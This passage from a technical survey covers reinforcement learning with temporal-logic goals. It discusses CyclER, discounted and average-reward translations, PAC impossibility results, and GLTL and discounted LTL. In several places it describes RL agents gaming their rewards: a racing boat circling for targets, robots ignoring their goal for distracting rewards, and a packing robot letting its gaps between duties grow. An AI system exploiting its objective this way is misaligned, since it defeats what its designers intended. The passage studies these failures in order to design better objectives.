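Copies of past moves don't help much if the robot rarely makes a useful move or if something else distracts it. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CyclER, a method that rewards partial progress instead. CyclER lists all the direct paths through the automaton from one accepting state to the next. When the robot reaches an accepting state or the episode ends, CyclER picks the path along which the robot had got furthest. Each transition on that path then earns $1/|c|$, where $|c|$ is the path's length.

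In the main example, a robot has to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow zone while avoiding a blue one. Suppose it has reached red and green when the episode ends. One path through the automaton goes through red, green and yellow separately, and the robot has earned 2/3 on it. Another path requires the robot to be in green and yellow at the same time, and on that path it would earn 1/2 for reaching red. The method uses the higher total, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance that the zones don't overlap. Under eventual discounting, the same episode would have earned nothing.

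Each transition earns its reward only once between visits to an accepting state. Otherwise, a robot might collect the reward for the same progress repeatedly and never reach the next accepting state, like the racing boat that keeps circling for targets.

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in three continuous worlds that also offered rewards unrelated to the goal, so the robot had a reason to neglect it. They trained with five random seeds and ran the best policies 50 times over a longer period. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run.

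| Method | Coloured zones on a plane | Robot visiting four zones | Robot pressing two buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| LCER | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LCER without the other rewards | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With the other rewards present, the LCER robots ignored the goal and collected those rewards instead. Removing the other rewards helped only a little, so distraction explains only part of the difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because in the two robot tasks CyclER also used signals that measure how close the robot is to meeting the condition for the next transition. But two other methods that used such signals made no accepting visits either. The number of visits per run is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring delay, and two visits are little evidence of whether a robot would continue forever.

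CyclER still discounts only at accepting visits. A full round earns 1 in total no matter how long it takes, so the robot gets guidance on what to do next but no reason to do it soon.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Sparse rewards remain a central problem in this research. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, says earlier methods with proofs of optimality are impractical because designers don't know how to set the parameters and the algorithms need too much experience.

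*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) is about an agent that plans without knowing which world it is in. Each state includes everything the agent has learned so far, so there are infinitely many states, and the agent is even less likely to reach an accepting one by chance. The paper points out that rewards at accepting sets don't reflect how many steps the agent needs to get there. To guide the agent, the paper adds a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each product state. In the usual form of this technique, the agent receives an extra $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ when it moves from $s$ to $s'$, which rewards moves to states with higher potential.

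If every step is discounted, these bonuses add up to the same amount on every infinite run from a given start, so they speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Combining them with eventual discounting would take more care, because nothing is discounted between visits to accepting states, and a robot that stops just before one would keep the bonus for getting that close. On runs with infinitely many visits, the bonuses would still add up to the same amount, and a round of 10 steps would again be worth the same as a round of 1,000.

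Both replay and CyclER require the designer to know the automaton. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) drops this requirement. Its agent can't see the automaton or the automaton's current state, and learns its own representation of its progress on the task.

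## What no discounted reward can reproduce, and average reward as a substitute

Any translation into discounted reward requires the designer to fit a parameter such as $\zeta$ or $\gamma$ to an unknown environment. The reason is easiest to see with a button that may or may not work.

### A stiff button

Suppose that each press works with probability $p$ and otherwise changes nothing, so the robot can try again. The robot can also use a hammer, which sets off the button with probability 1/2 and otherwise destroys it. The goal is $F\,\textit{pressed}$. If $p$ is positive, however small, a robot that keeps pressing succeeds with probability 1 and should not use the hammer. If $p = 0$, pressing never works and the hammer is the robot's only chance. The value of always pressing therefore drops from 1 to 0 when $p$ reaches 0.

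Discounted reward can't reproduce this jump. If no single reward exceeds $R$ in size, everything after step $N$ is worth at most $\gamma^N R/(1-\gamma)$, and a tiny change in $p$ hardly affects the first $N$ steps. The discounted value of any policy is therefore continuous in $p$. Suppose some reward and discount factor gave the right behaviour for every $p$. For each positive $p$, pressing would have to earn at least as much as any policy that uses the hammer. By continuity, the same would hold at $p = 0$, so it would be optimal to press a button that never works forever, although a robot that does this has no chance of meeting the goal.

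For example, suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the button first works. Pressing the button is then worth $p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, and picking up the hammer is worth 1/2. The robot picks up the hammer if $p$ is below about 0.0099 when $\gamma = 0.99$, or below about 0.0001 when $\gamma = 0.9999$. The threshold falls as $\gamma$ rises, but it stays above zero for every $\gamma < 1$.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls a translation from goals to rewards *optimality-preserving* if it meets two conditions. The reward can be computed from the states, actions, labels and goal, without the transition probabilities, and every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the goal, whatever those probabilities are. The paper proves that no such translation turns all LTL goals into discounted reward, even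 if a reward machine lets the reward depend on the past. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the result already covers reachability.

Alur and colleagues also let the designer change the MDP itself, as the random exit does when it ends a run with probability $1-\zeta$. They proved that even then, no *robust* reduction to discounted reward exists for reachability or safety. A reduction is robust if nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the goal.

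### Very late looks like never

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL goals allow a PAC guarantee when any learning algorithm may be used, not just one based on discounted reward. An algorithm with this guarantee returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose chance of success is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

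Their proof uses pairs of worlds. The simplest pair amounts to a room with two levers and a door. In one world, each pull of the left lever opens the door with probability $p$, and each pull of the right lever locks it for good with probability $p$. Otherwise, a pull does nothing. In the other world, the levers are swapped. The goal is that the door eventually opens.

1. Always pulling the correct lever succeeds with probability 1. For any policy, the chances of success in the two worlds add up to 1, so no policy is within $\epsilon < 1/2$ of the best in both.
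2. If none of the agent's $N$ trial pulls has had any effect, its record is equally likely in either world. In at least one of them, the algorithm then picks a good policy with probability at most 1/2.
3. The chance that no trial pull has any effect is at least $(1-p)^N$. So in one of the worlds the algorithm fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$.

To keep the failure probability at or below $\delta$, the agent needs

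$$N \ \geq\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$ this is 161 if $p = 0.01$, 1,609 if $p = 0.001$, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Both worlds have three states and two actions whatever $p$ is, so no number that the designer computes from their size will always be enough. A finite record can't distinguish a lever that opens the door very late from one that never does.

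This matters only because the goal puts no limit on delay. If the door had to open within 100 steps and $p$ were one in a million, even the correct lever would succeed with probability only about 0.0001, so picking the wrong one would lower the chance of success by at most that much. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect, since the correct lever is then also worth about 0.0001. Discounted reward has PAC guarantees because events too rare to show up in the sample contribute so little to its value, and for the same reason it can't reproduce the goal. If a robust reduction existed and came with a way to compute how close to optimal the discounted policy had to be, learning through it would give reachability the PAC guarantee that the lever example rules out.

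Yang and colleagues proved the same bound for every goal that no fixed number of steps can settle. Each such goal has a run that repeats a loop forever, where leaving the loop, however late, would reverse whether the goal is met. For $F\,\textit{pressed}$, this is the run in which the agent waits forever, and for $G\,\neg\textit{jammed}$, it is a run in which nothing ever jams. They label the states of the two worlds so that one outcome of pulling the levers continues the loop and the other leaves it. Meeting the goal then amounts to opening the door.

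The impossibility therefore affects "always" as much as "eventually". It holds however the agent explores, because the proof lets the algorithm sample any action in any state. If the first $H$ steps always determine whether the goal is met, however, a PAC guarantee exists, and the number of samples grows at most with the fourth power of $H$. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all safety goals. Their theorem leaves open whether some infinite-horizon goals might be learnable one at a time, but Yang and colleagues ruled this out.

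Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning methods, each pairing one of five reward schemes (including the random exit and the two discount factors) with one of three standard learning algorithms. They ran these on the lever problem for five values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001, with between 10 and 100,000 samples, and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For each $p$ this share rose towards 1 with more samples, but smaller values of $p$ required more of them. A grid world with traps and sticky cells gave similar results. They describe the growth in the number of samples required as exponential. But they lowered $p$ by a constant factor each time, so the growth in proportion to $1/p$ that the formula implies would also look exponential from one test to the next.

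### What the designer would have to know

Knowing something about the environment can restore the guarantee. Palasamudram and colleagues list three quantities that earlier work has used: the smallest positive transition probability, a mixing time (how long the agent's behaviour takes to settle into its long-run pattern), and an expected distance to the target. Each limits how late a relevant event can be. A designer who knows that every positive transition probability is at least 0.001 can conclude after enough failed pulls that a lever probably never works.

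Wagner and colleagues worked out almost exactly how much data such knowledge saves. Let $B$ be the longest expected time, over all starting states and all deterministic memoryless policies, before the agent settles into the states it will keep revisiting. For reachability, knowing a bound on $B$ is enough, and the agent needs about $B/\epsilon^2$ samples of each action in each state, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the lever problem $B$ is $1/p$, so a bound on $B$ also limits how small $p$ can be.

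For a goal that has to recur, $B$ isn't enough. In their example, one action gives the agent a 1/2 chance of meeting the goal. Another takes it to a pair of states in which it will stay, and from there each attempt to reach the target succeeds with probability $\beta$. If $\beta$ is positive, the agent reaches the target infinitely often, and if it is 0, never. The agent settles within two steps in both cases, so $B$ reveals nothing about $\beta$. The designer also needs a lower bound $p$ on the positive transition probabilities inside end components, and the number of samples becomes about

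$$\frac1p + \frac{B}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With $B = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the second term is 40,000. The first term adds 1,000 if $p$ is 0.001, but 1,000,000 if $p$ is 0.000001. Wagner and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better.

The same formula covers the constrained recurrence objectives described earlier, such as serving customers forever while returning to a charger often enough. The algorithm identifies the end components from observed transitions and collapses them, so the only remaining choice is which component to reach. The constraint does not change the order of magnitude of the sample size.

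### Guarantees without a date

If the designer knows none of these quantities, an algorithm can still *converge in the limit*, meaning that, with probability 1, the success probabilities of the policies it produces approach the best possible one. Like an "eventually" goal, this guarantee has no deadline, so it holds however late the good policies arrive.

Palasamudram and colleagues obtain it for reachability by guessing a lower bound on the smallest transition probability. Their algorithm runs in stages $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and the guess in stage $k$ is $1/2^k$. Each stage aims for a policy within $1/2^k$ of the best, with a failure probability of at most $1/2^k$. The algorithm simulates the world, builds a model from all the data collected so far, collapses the end components and computes the best policy for that model.

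Suppose the smallest transition probability is 0.01. The algorithm's guesses are too high until stage 7, when it assumes 1/128, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Suppose also that the best policy without memory succeeds with probability 0.001 more than the next best. From stage 10 the tolerance is at most 1/1,024, so any policy within it must be optimal. The chances of failure from stage 10 onwards add up to less than 0.002. Because the sum over all stages is finite, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some point every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. This is stronger than convergence, which would allow policies that keep improving but never become optimal.

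The algorithm can't indicate when it has reached that point. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap between the best and next-best policies, but for the lever problem with $p = 0.01$ the bound is only about $4 \times 10^{-30}$, and the tolerance doesn't fall that low until stage 98. The actual gap is 1, since the correct lever always succeeds and the wrong one always fails.

In practice the algorithm did far better than the bound. Palasamudram and colleagues ran a modified version ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks. In the median benchmark, the success rate of the learned policies stopped changing at stage 2. The success rate also settled at stage 2 on a version of the dining philosophers problem, in which processes compete for shared resources, but the computed upper and lower bounds on the best success probability began to converge only around stage 16. Someone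 who didn't know the true answer would therefore have waited much longer before trusting the policy. One benchmark, Zeroconf, is less informative than the others because its best success probability is 0, so every policy is optimal.

Wagner and colleagues treat recurrence similarly. After $N$ samples of each action in each state, they assume that the settling time $B$ is at most $N^{1/4}$ steps and set the target accuracy to $N^{-1/4}$. These values are 10 steps and 0.1 with 10,000 samples, and 100 steps and 0.01 with 100 million.

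Regret-free learning is a weaker guarantee. Regret is the total amount by which an agent's policies have fallen short of the best one. A learner is regret-free if its average regret per round goes to zero. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues published an algorithm with this property for LTL goals. Palasamudram and colleagues object that such a learner may still produce infinitely many bad policies. It could use a bad one in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which makes 10 of the first 1,000 rounds and 20 of the first million. Mistakes that keep getting rarer in this way don't change the long-run average regret, just as the packing robot's ever rarer presses didn't change its long-run average reward.

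### Average reward with memory

Long-run average reward can reproduce the jump that discounting smooths out. Suppose the robot with the stiff button receives a reward of 1 for every step after the button has worked. Its long-run average is 1 from pressing when $p$ is positive, 0 from pressing when $p = 0$, and 1/2 from using the hammer. A robot that maximises this average therefore makes the right choice for every $p$.

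However, the reward has to depend on the past. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show why in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, using the example of a car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step the car can stay where it is or drive to the station, from which it then returns. Suppose the reward depends only on the current move. Every successful run makes one visit and otherwise stays put forever, so its average is the reward for staying put, whether the visit comes today or after a million steps. A car that never visits the station earns the same average, so no choice of such rewards can distinguish success from failure.

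A reward machine that counts visits solves this. It gives a reward of 1 at each step while the count is exactly one and 0 otherwise, so a car's average reward is 1 if it visits exactly once, no matter when, and 0 if it never visits or visits more than once. Le and colleagues proved that every omega-regular goal has an optimality-preserving translation of this kind, settling a problem that Alur and colleagues had left open.

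Le and colleagues pick out smaller accepting components within the accepting end components, with only one allowed action in each state, such as going from A to B and back without stopping. Only runs that eventually commit to one of these smaller components get an average reward of 1. If every step inside an accepting end component gave a reward of 1, a patrolling robot that settled in room A would get the same average. Once a robot commits to one of the smaller components, its absences can't keep growing, because the fixed actions return it to an accepting state after the same average number of steps each time. However, it can still take any finite time to commit, and a component with a round of 1,000 steps gives the same average reward as one with a round of 10.

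Le and colleagues learn an optimal policy by approximately solving a series of discounted problems, with discount factors that approach 1. The policies converge in the limit without any assumption about the environment. The method has no PAC guarantee, which is impossible for average reward as well. Palasamudram and colleagues criticise the method because Le and colleagues didn't implement it, and because one can't tell from the series of discount factors when the policies become good.

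### Standing duties in a world without restarts

Kazemi and colleagues use average reward for a robot that learns in one uninterrupted run. Most of the methods so far return the agent to its starting state after each episode, which isn't possible for a factory controller that runs continuously. Without restarts, the agent couldn't recover from a mistake that made the goal impossible to achieve, so Kazemi and colleagues restrict the goals and the environment to rule out such mistakes.

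The goal has to be an *absolute liveness* property, meaning that at least one run satisfies it and that adding any finite history to the front of such a run gives a run that also satisfies it. In LTL, a satisfiable formula $\varphi$ has this property if it is equivalent to $F\varphi$. Both $F\,\textit{pressed}$ and $GF\,\textit{pressed}$ qualify. The formula $a \lor Fb$ is a liveness property but not an absolute one. A run that begins with $a$ and never contains $b$ satisfies it, but adding a first step with neither $a$ nor $b$ gives a run that does not.

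A designer can turn any goal $\varphi$ into an absolute liveness property by replacing it with $F\varphi$, but the new goal can be much weaker. "The floor is always clean" becomes "from some point on, the floor is always clean", which allows any finite number of dirty days.

The environment has to be *communicating*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The best probability of meeting an absolute liveness goal is then either 0 or 1. No action can permanently destroy the robot, so it never has to choose between speed and safety, as it did with the hanging wire. This requirement excludes many real machines, because they can break.

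Adding an automaton can undo the communicating property. For the goal $FG\,a \lor FG\,\neg a$, the automaton has two accepting states, and a run that enters one can't reach the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state at any time. The reward is 1 for an accepting transition, a negative number $c$ for a reset, and 0 otherwise.

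The penalty $c$ has to be large enough that a policy can't gain by resetting forever. If a policy resets in a fraction $f$ of its steps, its average reward is at most $fc + (1-f)$, which is negative when $c \leq -1/f$. Let $f_{\min}$ be a lower bound on this fraction for policies without extra memory that reset infinitely often. Then any $c$ below $-1/f_{\min}$ works. For example, if such policies reset in at least one step out of 100, any $c$ below $-100$ works. An optimal policy without extra memory then eventually stops resetting and takes accepting transitions forever, and its earlier mistakes don't matter because the goal ignores any finite history. The designer again has to guess a number that depends on the unknown environment. In the tests, a penalty of $-1$ was enough for eight of the ten tasks, and one task used $-150$.

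### Comparison with discounting

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two older ones, the random exit and the two discount factors, on ten tasks. They trained each method without restarts for 10 million steps, using 200 randomly chosen settings per task. On every task, at least some settings of their method produced a policy that meets the goal with certainty, whereas on many tasks no setting of the older methods did. This confirms that the reset action is useful, but the older methods rely on episodes, so training without restarts put them at a disadvantage.

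When the older methods could restart, all three learned optimal policies, and the training times were mixed. Kazemi and colleagues tuned each method's settings by hand to minimize training time.

| Task | States in the product | Average reward, no restarts | Random exit, restarts | Two factors, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 s | 7.09 s | 12.56 s |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s | 9.88 s |
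| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 s | 3.88 s | 8.79 s |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 s | 1.81 s | 2.61 s |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 s | 3.91 s | 2.53 s |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 s | 1.12 s | 1.02 s |
| ishift | 29 | 0.03 s | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 s | 3.45 s | 3.09 s |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 s | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 s | 3.94 s | 2.33 s |

Average reward learned fastest on three tasks and slowest on three others, including the two largest, so these results don't suggest that it learns faster in general. Its advantage is that it needs no restarts.

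### Delay under a long-run average

A long-run average ignores any finite delay. For $F\,\textit{pressed}$, the automaton takes accepting transitions forever after the press, so the average is 1 whether the robot presses at step 1 or at step 1,000,000. Like the probability of success, the average therefore gives the robot no reason to press now rather than later.

The learning algorithm that Kazemi and colleagues use isn't indifferent, though. Differential Q-learning keeps an estimate $\bar r$ of the best average reward and, after each step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, corrects its value for the action in proportion to

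$$r - \bar r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

In the button example $\bar r$ approaches 1. If the value of *pressed* is set to 0, pressing is worth $0 - 1 + 0 = -1$, because it earns nothing in that step and leads to *pressed*. Waiting also earns nothing but leads back to *unpressed*, so it is worth $0 - 1 - 1 = -2$. The robot loses a step's reward each time it waits, so once the estimates have converged it presses immediately. This breaks the tie without a discount factor, although the robot acts promptly because of the algorithm, not the objective.

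As with the arbiter's reward for quick grants, an average penalises growing gaps if the designer rewards the duty itself. A robot that earns 1 for each press averages 0 if its waits keep growing. For $FG\,a$, where most transitions are accepting, failures can instead become too rare to lower the average. Kazemi and colleagues describe a policy that stays at $a$ for one step before resetting, then two steps, then three, and so on. If it also leaves $a$ at each reset, it fails the goal, but its average is 1, the same as that of a policy that stays at $a$ forever. Their theorem excludes this case because it covers only policies without extra memory, which can't count the rounds.

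An agent with a separate reward to maximise, like the packing robot, also gains by letting the gaps grow. To prevent this, Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the reward machine. While the bit is 0, the agent collects its ordinary reward, and after each step the bit changes to 1 with probability $\beta$. The agent then earns less per step than it ever could while the bit was 0, until an accepting transition resets the bit. With $\beta = 0.05$, the robot packs 20 boxes on average before each press, and fewer than 1% of its waits exceed 100 steps.

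For any tolerance, a small enough $\beta$ brings the average reward within that tolerance of the best possible, using finite memory and without lowering the probability of fulfilling the duty. To reach the best average exactly, the agent has to lower $\beta$ towards 0 as it runs, and its waits then grow without limit. In a two-state test like the packing problem, Kazemi and colleagues report an average reward of 0.999. Their default, a constant $\beta$ of 0.05, would have limited the average to about 0.95, so the agent presumably used a smaller or falling $\beta$ and collected the extra reward by attending to its duty less often.

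## Goals that lose value with time

A finite delay does not change a long-run average, and the robot trained on such an average pressed its button promptly only because of its learning algorithm. A designer who cares about delay can instead redefine "eventually" in the goal so that a late success counts less than an early one.

### An "eventually" that can expire

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) proposed geometric LTL (GLTL) in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. In GLTL, every "eventually", "always" and "until" has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that an operator survives a step. (The paper uses one symbol for the probability of surviving in some places and of expiring in others.) "Eventually $p$", written $F_\lambda\,p$, requires $p$ to come true before the operator expires. "Always $q$", written $G_\lambda\,q$, requires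 $q$ to hold only until the operator expires.

If the robot first presses at step $n$, counting from 0, it satisfies $F_\lambda\,\textit{pressed}$ with probability $\lambda^n$. For $\lambda = 0.99$, this is 0.90 at step 10, 0.37 at step 100 and 0.00004 at step 1,000. Waiting therefore has a lower value than pressing now, whereas the two tie under a plain "eventually". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that always picking the highest-valued action is optimal under discounting but not for a plain "eventually".

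Littman and colleagues mainly wanted a task description that still works when the environment changes, rather than a way to make agents prompt. They argued that rewards often fail when the environment changes. In their example, an agent has to reach a goal without touching a bad state. On one route, the agent touches a bad state once and then reaches the goal. On the other, it gets stuck in a bad state forever with probability $p$, and otherwise reaches the goal without touching one. The second route is the right choice whenever $p$ is below 1.

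Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, minus $r$ for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. With $p = 0.1$, any $r$ above 0.16 produces the right choice, but with $p = 0.3$, no penalty does. A trapped agent is penalized at every step, for a discounted total of five times the penalty for one visit, so when $p$ exceeds 1/5, increasing $r$ lowers the second route's value more than the first's. The formula $\neg\textit{bad}\ U_\lambda\,\textit{goal}$ gives the first route a score of 0 and the second a positive score for every $p$ below 1.

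To plan for such a formula, Littman and colleagues turn it into a small MDP that moves to an accepting state on success and a rejecting state on failure or expiry. They combine it with the environment and give a reward of 1 for reaching an accepting state. In a 25-cell grid, a robot had to reach red without touching blue and then go to green. The combined MDP had 98 states. The optimal policy went around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to green, because the ban on blue ends once the robot reaches red. They solved this MDP with known probabilities, so the test doesn't measure how fast an agent would learn the task.

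### A score instead of a probability

Discounted LTL removes the element of chance and gives each run a score between 0 and 1. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, introduced it for judging how well a system meets its specification. They object to fixed time limits because these divide the future into a few zones, although the difference between "near" and "far" is gradual. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, adapted the logic to agents that learn. Writing $[\varphi]_i$ for the score of $\varphi$ from step $i$ onwards, the main rules are

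$$[\neg\varphi]_0 = 1-[\varphi]_0, \qquad [\varphi\lor\psi]_0 = \max\{[\varphi]_0,[\psi]_0\}, \qquad [F_\lambda\varphi]_0 = \sup_{i\ge 0}\lambda^i[\varphi]_i,$$

with $G_\lambda\varphi$ short for $\neg F_\lambda\neg\varphi$. So $F_\lambda\,p$ scores $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first holds at step $n$, and $G_\lambda\,p$ scores $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$. If $p$ never fails, $G_\lambda\,p$ scores 1.

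For a single operator, these scores equal the GLTL probabilities, but the two logics differ when a formula combines operators. If $\lambda = 0.9$ and a robot finishes both of its tasks at step 10, discounted LTL takes the lower of the two tasks' scores, which are both 0.35. In GLTL, each task has its own clock, and the probability that neither runs out before the robot finishes is 0.12.

Almagor and colleagues allow ordinary operators alongside discounted ones, while Alur and colleagues discount every temporal operator. The choice matters a lot for a recurring duty. The table gives scores for two robots with $\lambda = 0.99$.

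| Robot | $G\,F_\lambda\,\textit{pressed}$ | $G_\lambda F_\lambda\,\textit{pressed}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Presses at every tenth step, forever | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Presses at each of the first 1,000 steps, then never again | 0 | 0.99996 |

With an ordinary "always", the score depends on the longest wait, so a robot whose waits grow without limit, like the packing robot, scores 0. With a discounted "always", the formula no longer means "infinitely often". A robot that stops doing its duty after 1,000 steps scores higher than one that continues forever, because the neglect starts so late.

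A discounted goal can even require an agent to wait. The formula $G\,\neg\textit{pressed} \land F\,\textit{pressed}$ is a contradiction in LTL. Under discounting, a first press at step $n$ scores the lower of $1-\lambda^n$ and $\lambda^n$, which is highest when $\lambda^n$ is close to 1/2. With $\lambda = 0.99$, an agent does best by waiting 69 steps and then pressing, which scores about 0.5. Alur and colleagues use this example to show that the memory an agent needs grows with the discount factor, because it has to count the steps.

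### From formula to reward machine

If every operator in a formula has the same factor $\lambda$, an ordinary discounted reward can reproduce the score exactly. Alur and colleagues prove this by building a reward machine out of smaller ones, one for each part of the formula:

1. For a basic fact $p$, the machine checks the first state. If $p$ holds there, it pays $1-\lambda$ at every step from then on, which adds up to 1 after discounting. Otherwise it pays nothing.
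2. For "not $\varphi$", it replaces each reward $c$ in the machine for $\varphi$ with $(1-\lambda)-c$, which turns a total of $x$ into $1-x$.
3. For "next $\varphi$", it pays nothing for one step and then starts the machine for $\varphi$.
4. For "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", it runs both machines and pays whatever keeps its own total equal to the larger of theirs.
5. For "eventually $\varphi$", it uses the fact that $F_\lambda\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ now, or at the next step, or at the one after that, and so on". It starts a new copy of the machine for $\varphi$ at each step and treats the copies as in step 4.

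"Until" combines the same idea with a minimum. For $F_\lambda\,\textit{pressed}$, this gives a machine whose reward is zero before the first press and $1-\lambda$ at every step from the press onwards. The total discounted reward for a first press at step $n$ is therefore $\lambda^n$.

In step 4, the combined machine has to track the difference between the two totals, which makes it hard to keep the machine finite. It stores the difference divided by $\lambda^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps so far. Neither machine can collect more than $\lambda^n$ from then on, so once the stored number reaches 1 or $-1$, the machine that is behind can never overtake, and the combined machine drops it. This always happens within a bounded time unless the totals stay equal, because within any loop the machines give a constant reward, either 0 or $1-\lambda$. If the totals start equal and only one machine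 gives a reward, the stored number is $\lambda^{-n}-1$, which reaches 1 after 7 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$ and after 69 for $\lambda = 0.99$. The list of copies for "eventually" needs the same kind of bound.

An optimal policy with finite memory therefore exists, and any learning algorithm for discounted reward can search for it without knowing the transition probabilities. The translations of plain LTL worked only if the designer set a factor close enough to 1 for the particular environment. Here the factor is part of the goal, so the translation is exact for every environment.

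### When the discount factors differ

A designer may want different discount factors for different operators. In $F_{\lambda_1}G_{\lambda_2}\,p$, for example, $\lambda_1$ determines how much it matters that a stretch of $p$ starts early, and $\lambda_2$ determines how much it matters that the stretch is long. Finite memory may not be enough when the factors differ.

Alur and colleagues prove this with a three-state world, which one can picture as a bakery. The oven takes a random number of steps $h$ to heat up. The agent then bakes for $b$ steps, a number it chooses, and serves the bread. The goal is $F_{\lambda_1}G_{\lambda_2}\,\textit{baking} \land F_{\lambda_2}\,\textit{served}$ with $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$, and a run scores

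$$\min\bigl\{(1-\lambda_2^{\,b})\,\lambda_1^{\,h},\ \lambda_2^{\,h+b}\bigr\}.$$

Longer baking raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best $b$ is where the two are about equal. With $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.99$, the agent should bake for about 74 steps if the oven was ready after 1 step, 127 if it took 10, and 203 if it took 20. As the oven takes longer, the first term shrinks faster than the second, so the agent must bake longer to compensate. It must therefore remember $h$, which has no upper limit. If $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, the best $b$ is the same for every $h$.

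When Alur and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody knew whether an algorithm could always compute an optimal policy for unequal discount factors, even with known transition probabilities. An algorithm can still learn a nearly optimal policy, because such a policy doesn't have to handle the distant future correctly. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) had also aimed at near-optimal solutions, for a version of the logic that can also combine scores in other ways, such as averaging.

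### Learning from a finite sample

Goals in plain LTL have no PAC guarantee when any finite delay is acceptable, but goals in both discounted logics do. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) trace this difference to *uniform continuity* in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs that agree for their first $H$ steps differ in score by at most $\epsilon$. The plain formula $F\,\textit{pressed}$ is not uniformly continuous because, for any $H$, a run with no press and a run with its first press after step $H$ can agree for the first $H$ steps but score 0 and 1. Under $F_\lambda\,\textit{pressed}$, a run with a very late press also scores almost 0.

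Their proof cuts the problem off at step $H$. It scores each history of length $H$ as if the run continued in some arbitrary fixed way, which changes no score by more than $\epsilon$, and then applies an existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length. Alur and colleagues independently use the same kind of cut-off for discounted LTL, with

$$H \geq \frac{\log\epsilon}{\log\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest factor in the formula. For $\lambda_{\max} = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, 459 steps are enough. But the agent has to treat every history of labels as a separate state, and with a single proposition there are $2^{459}$ histories of that length. The proof establishes that learning is possible in principle. With equal factors, the reward machine is a far more practical way to do it.

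Alur and colleagues criticise GLTL because its meaning is unclear when one operator contains another. Yang and colleagues, writing in the same year, define it precisely. They give each operator its own random "expired" signal, rewrite the formula as an ordinary LTL formula that includes these signals, and define the score as the probability that the run satisfies it. They then prove that GLTL has a PAC guarantee. Their horizon is long because the proof relies on all the operators expiring at the same step. If each operator expires with probability 0.01 per step and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps for one operator, about 46,000 for two and 4.6 million for three.

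The same continuity limits the effect of errors in the agent's model. Suppose an action keeps a machine in a good state but lets it leave with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. As with the stiff button, the success probability for plain "always good" jumps, here from 1 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 0 for any larger $\varepsilon$. According to Littman and colleagues, the GLTL version has success probability

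$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 lowers the success probability only from 1 to 0.99. The paper bounds the sensitivity by $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, which is 100 here, but its formula implies a tighter bound of $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 10. The protection weakens as $\lambda$ approaches 1. At $\lambda = 0.9999$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 halves the success probability.

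This robustness comes from giving late failures less weight. A machine that leaves its good state with probability 0.001 per step will almost surely fail at some point, but its value under the formula is still 0.99. If the good state is "the reactor hasn't melted", the agent can learn the goal from a finite sample because a meltdown after a few hundred steps barely lowers the value.

### Speed against certainty

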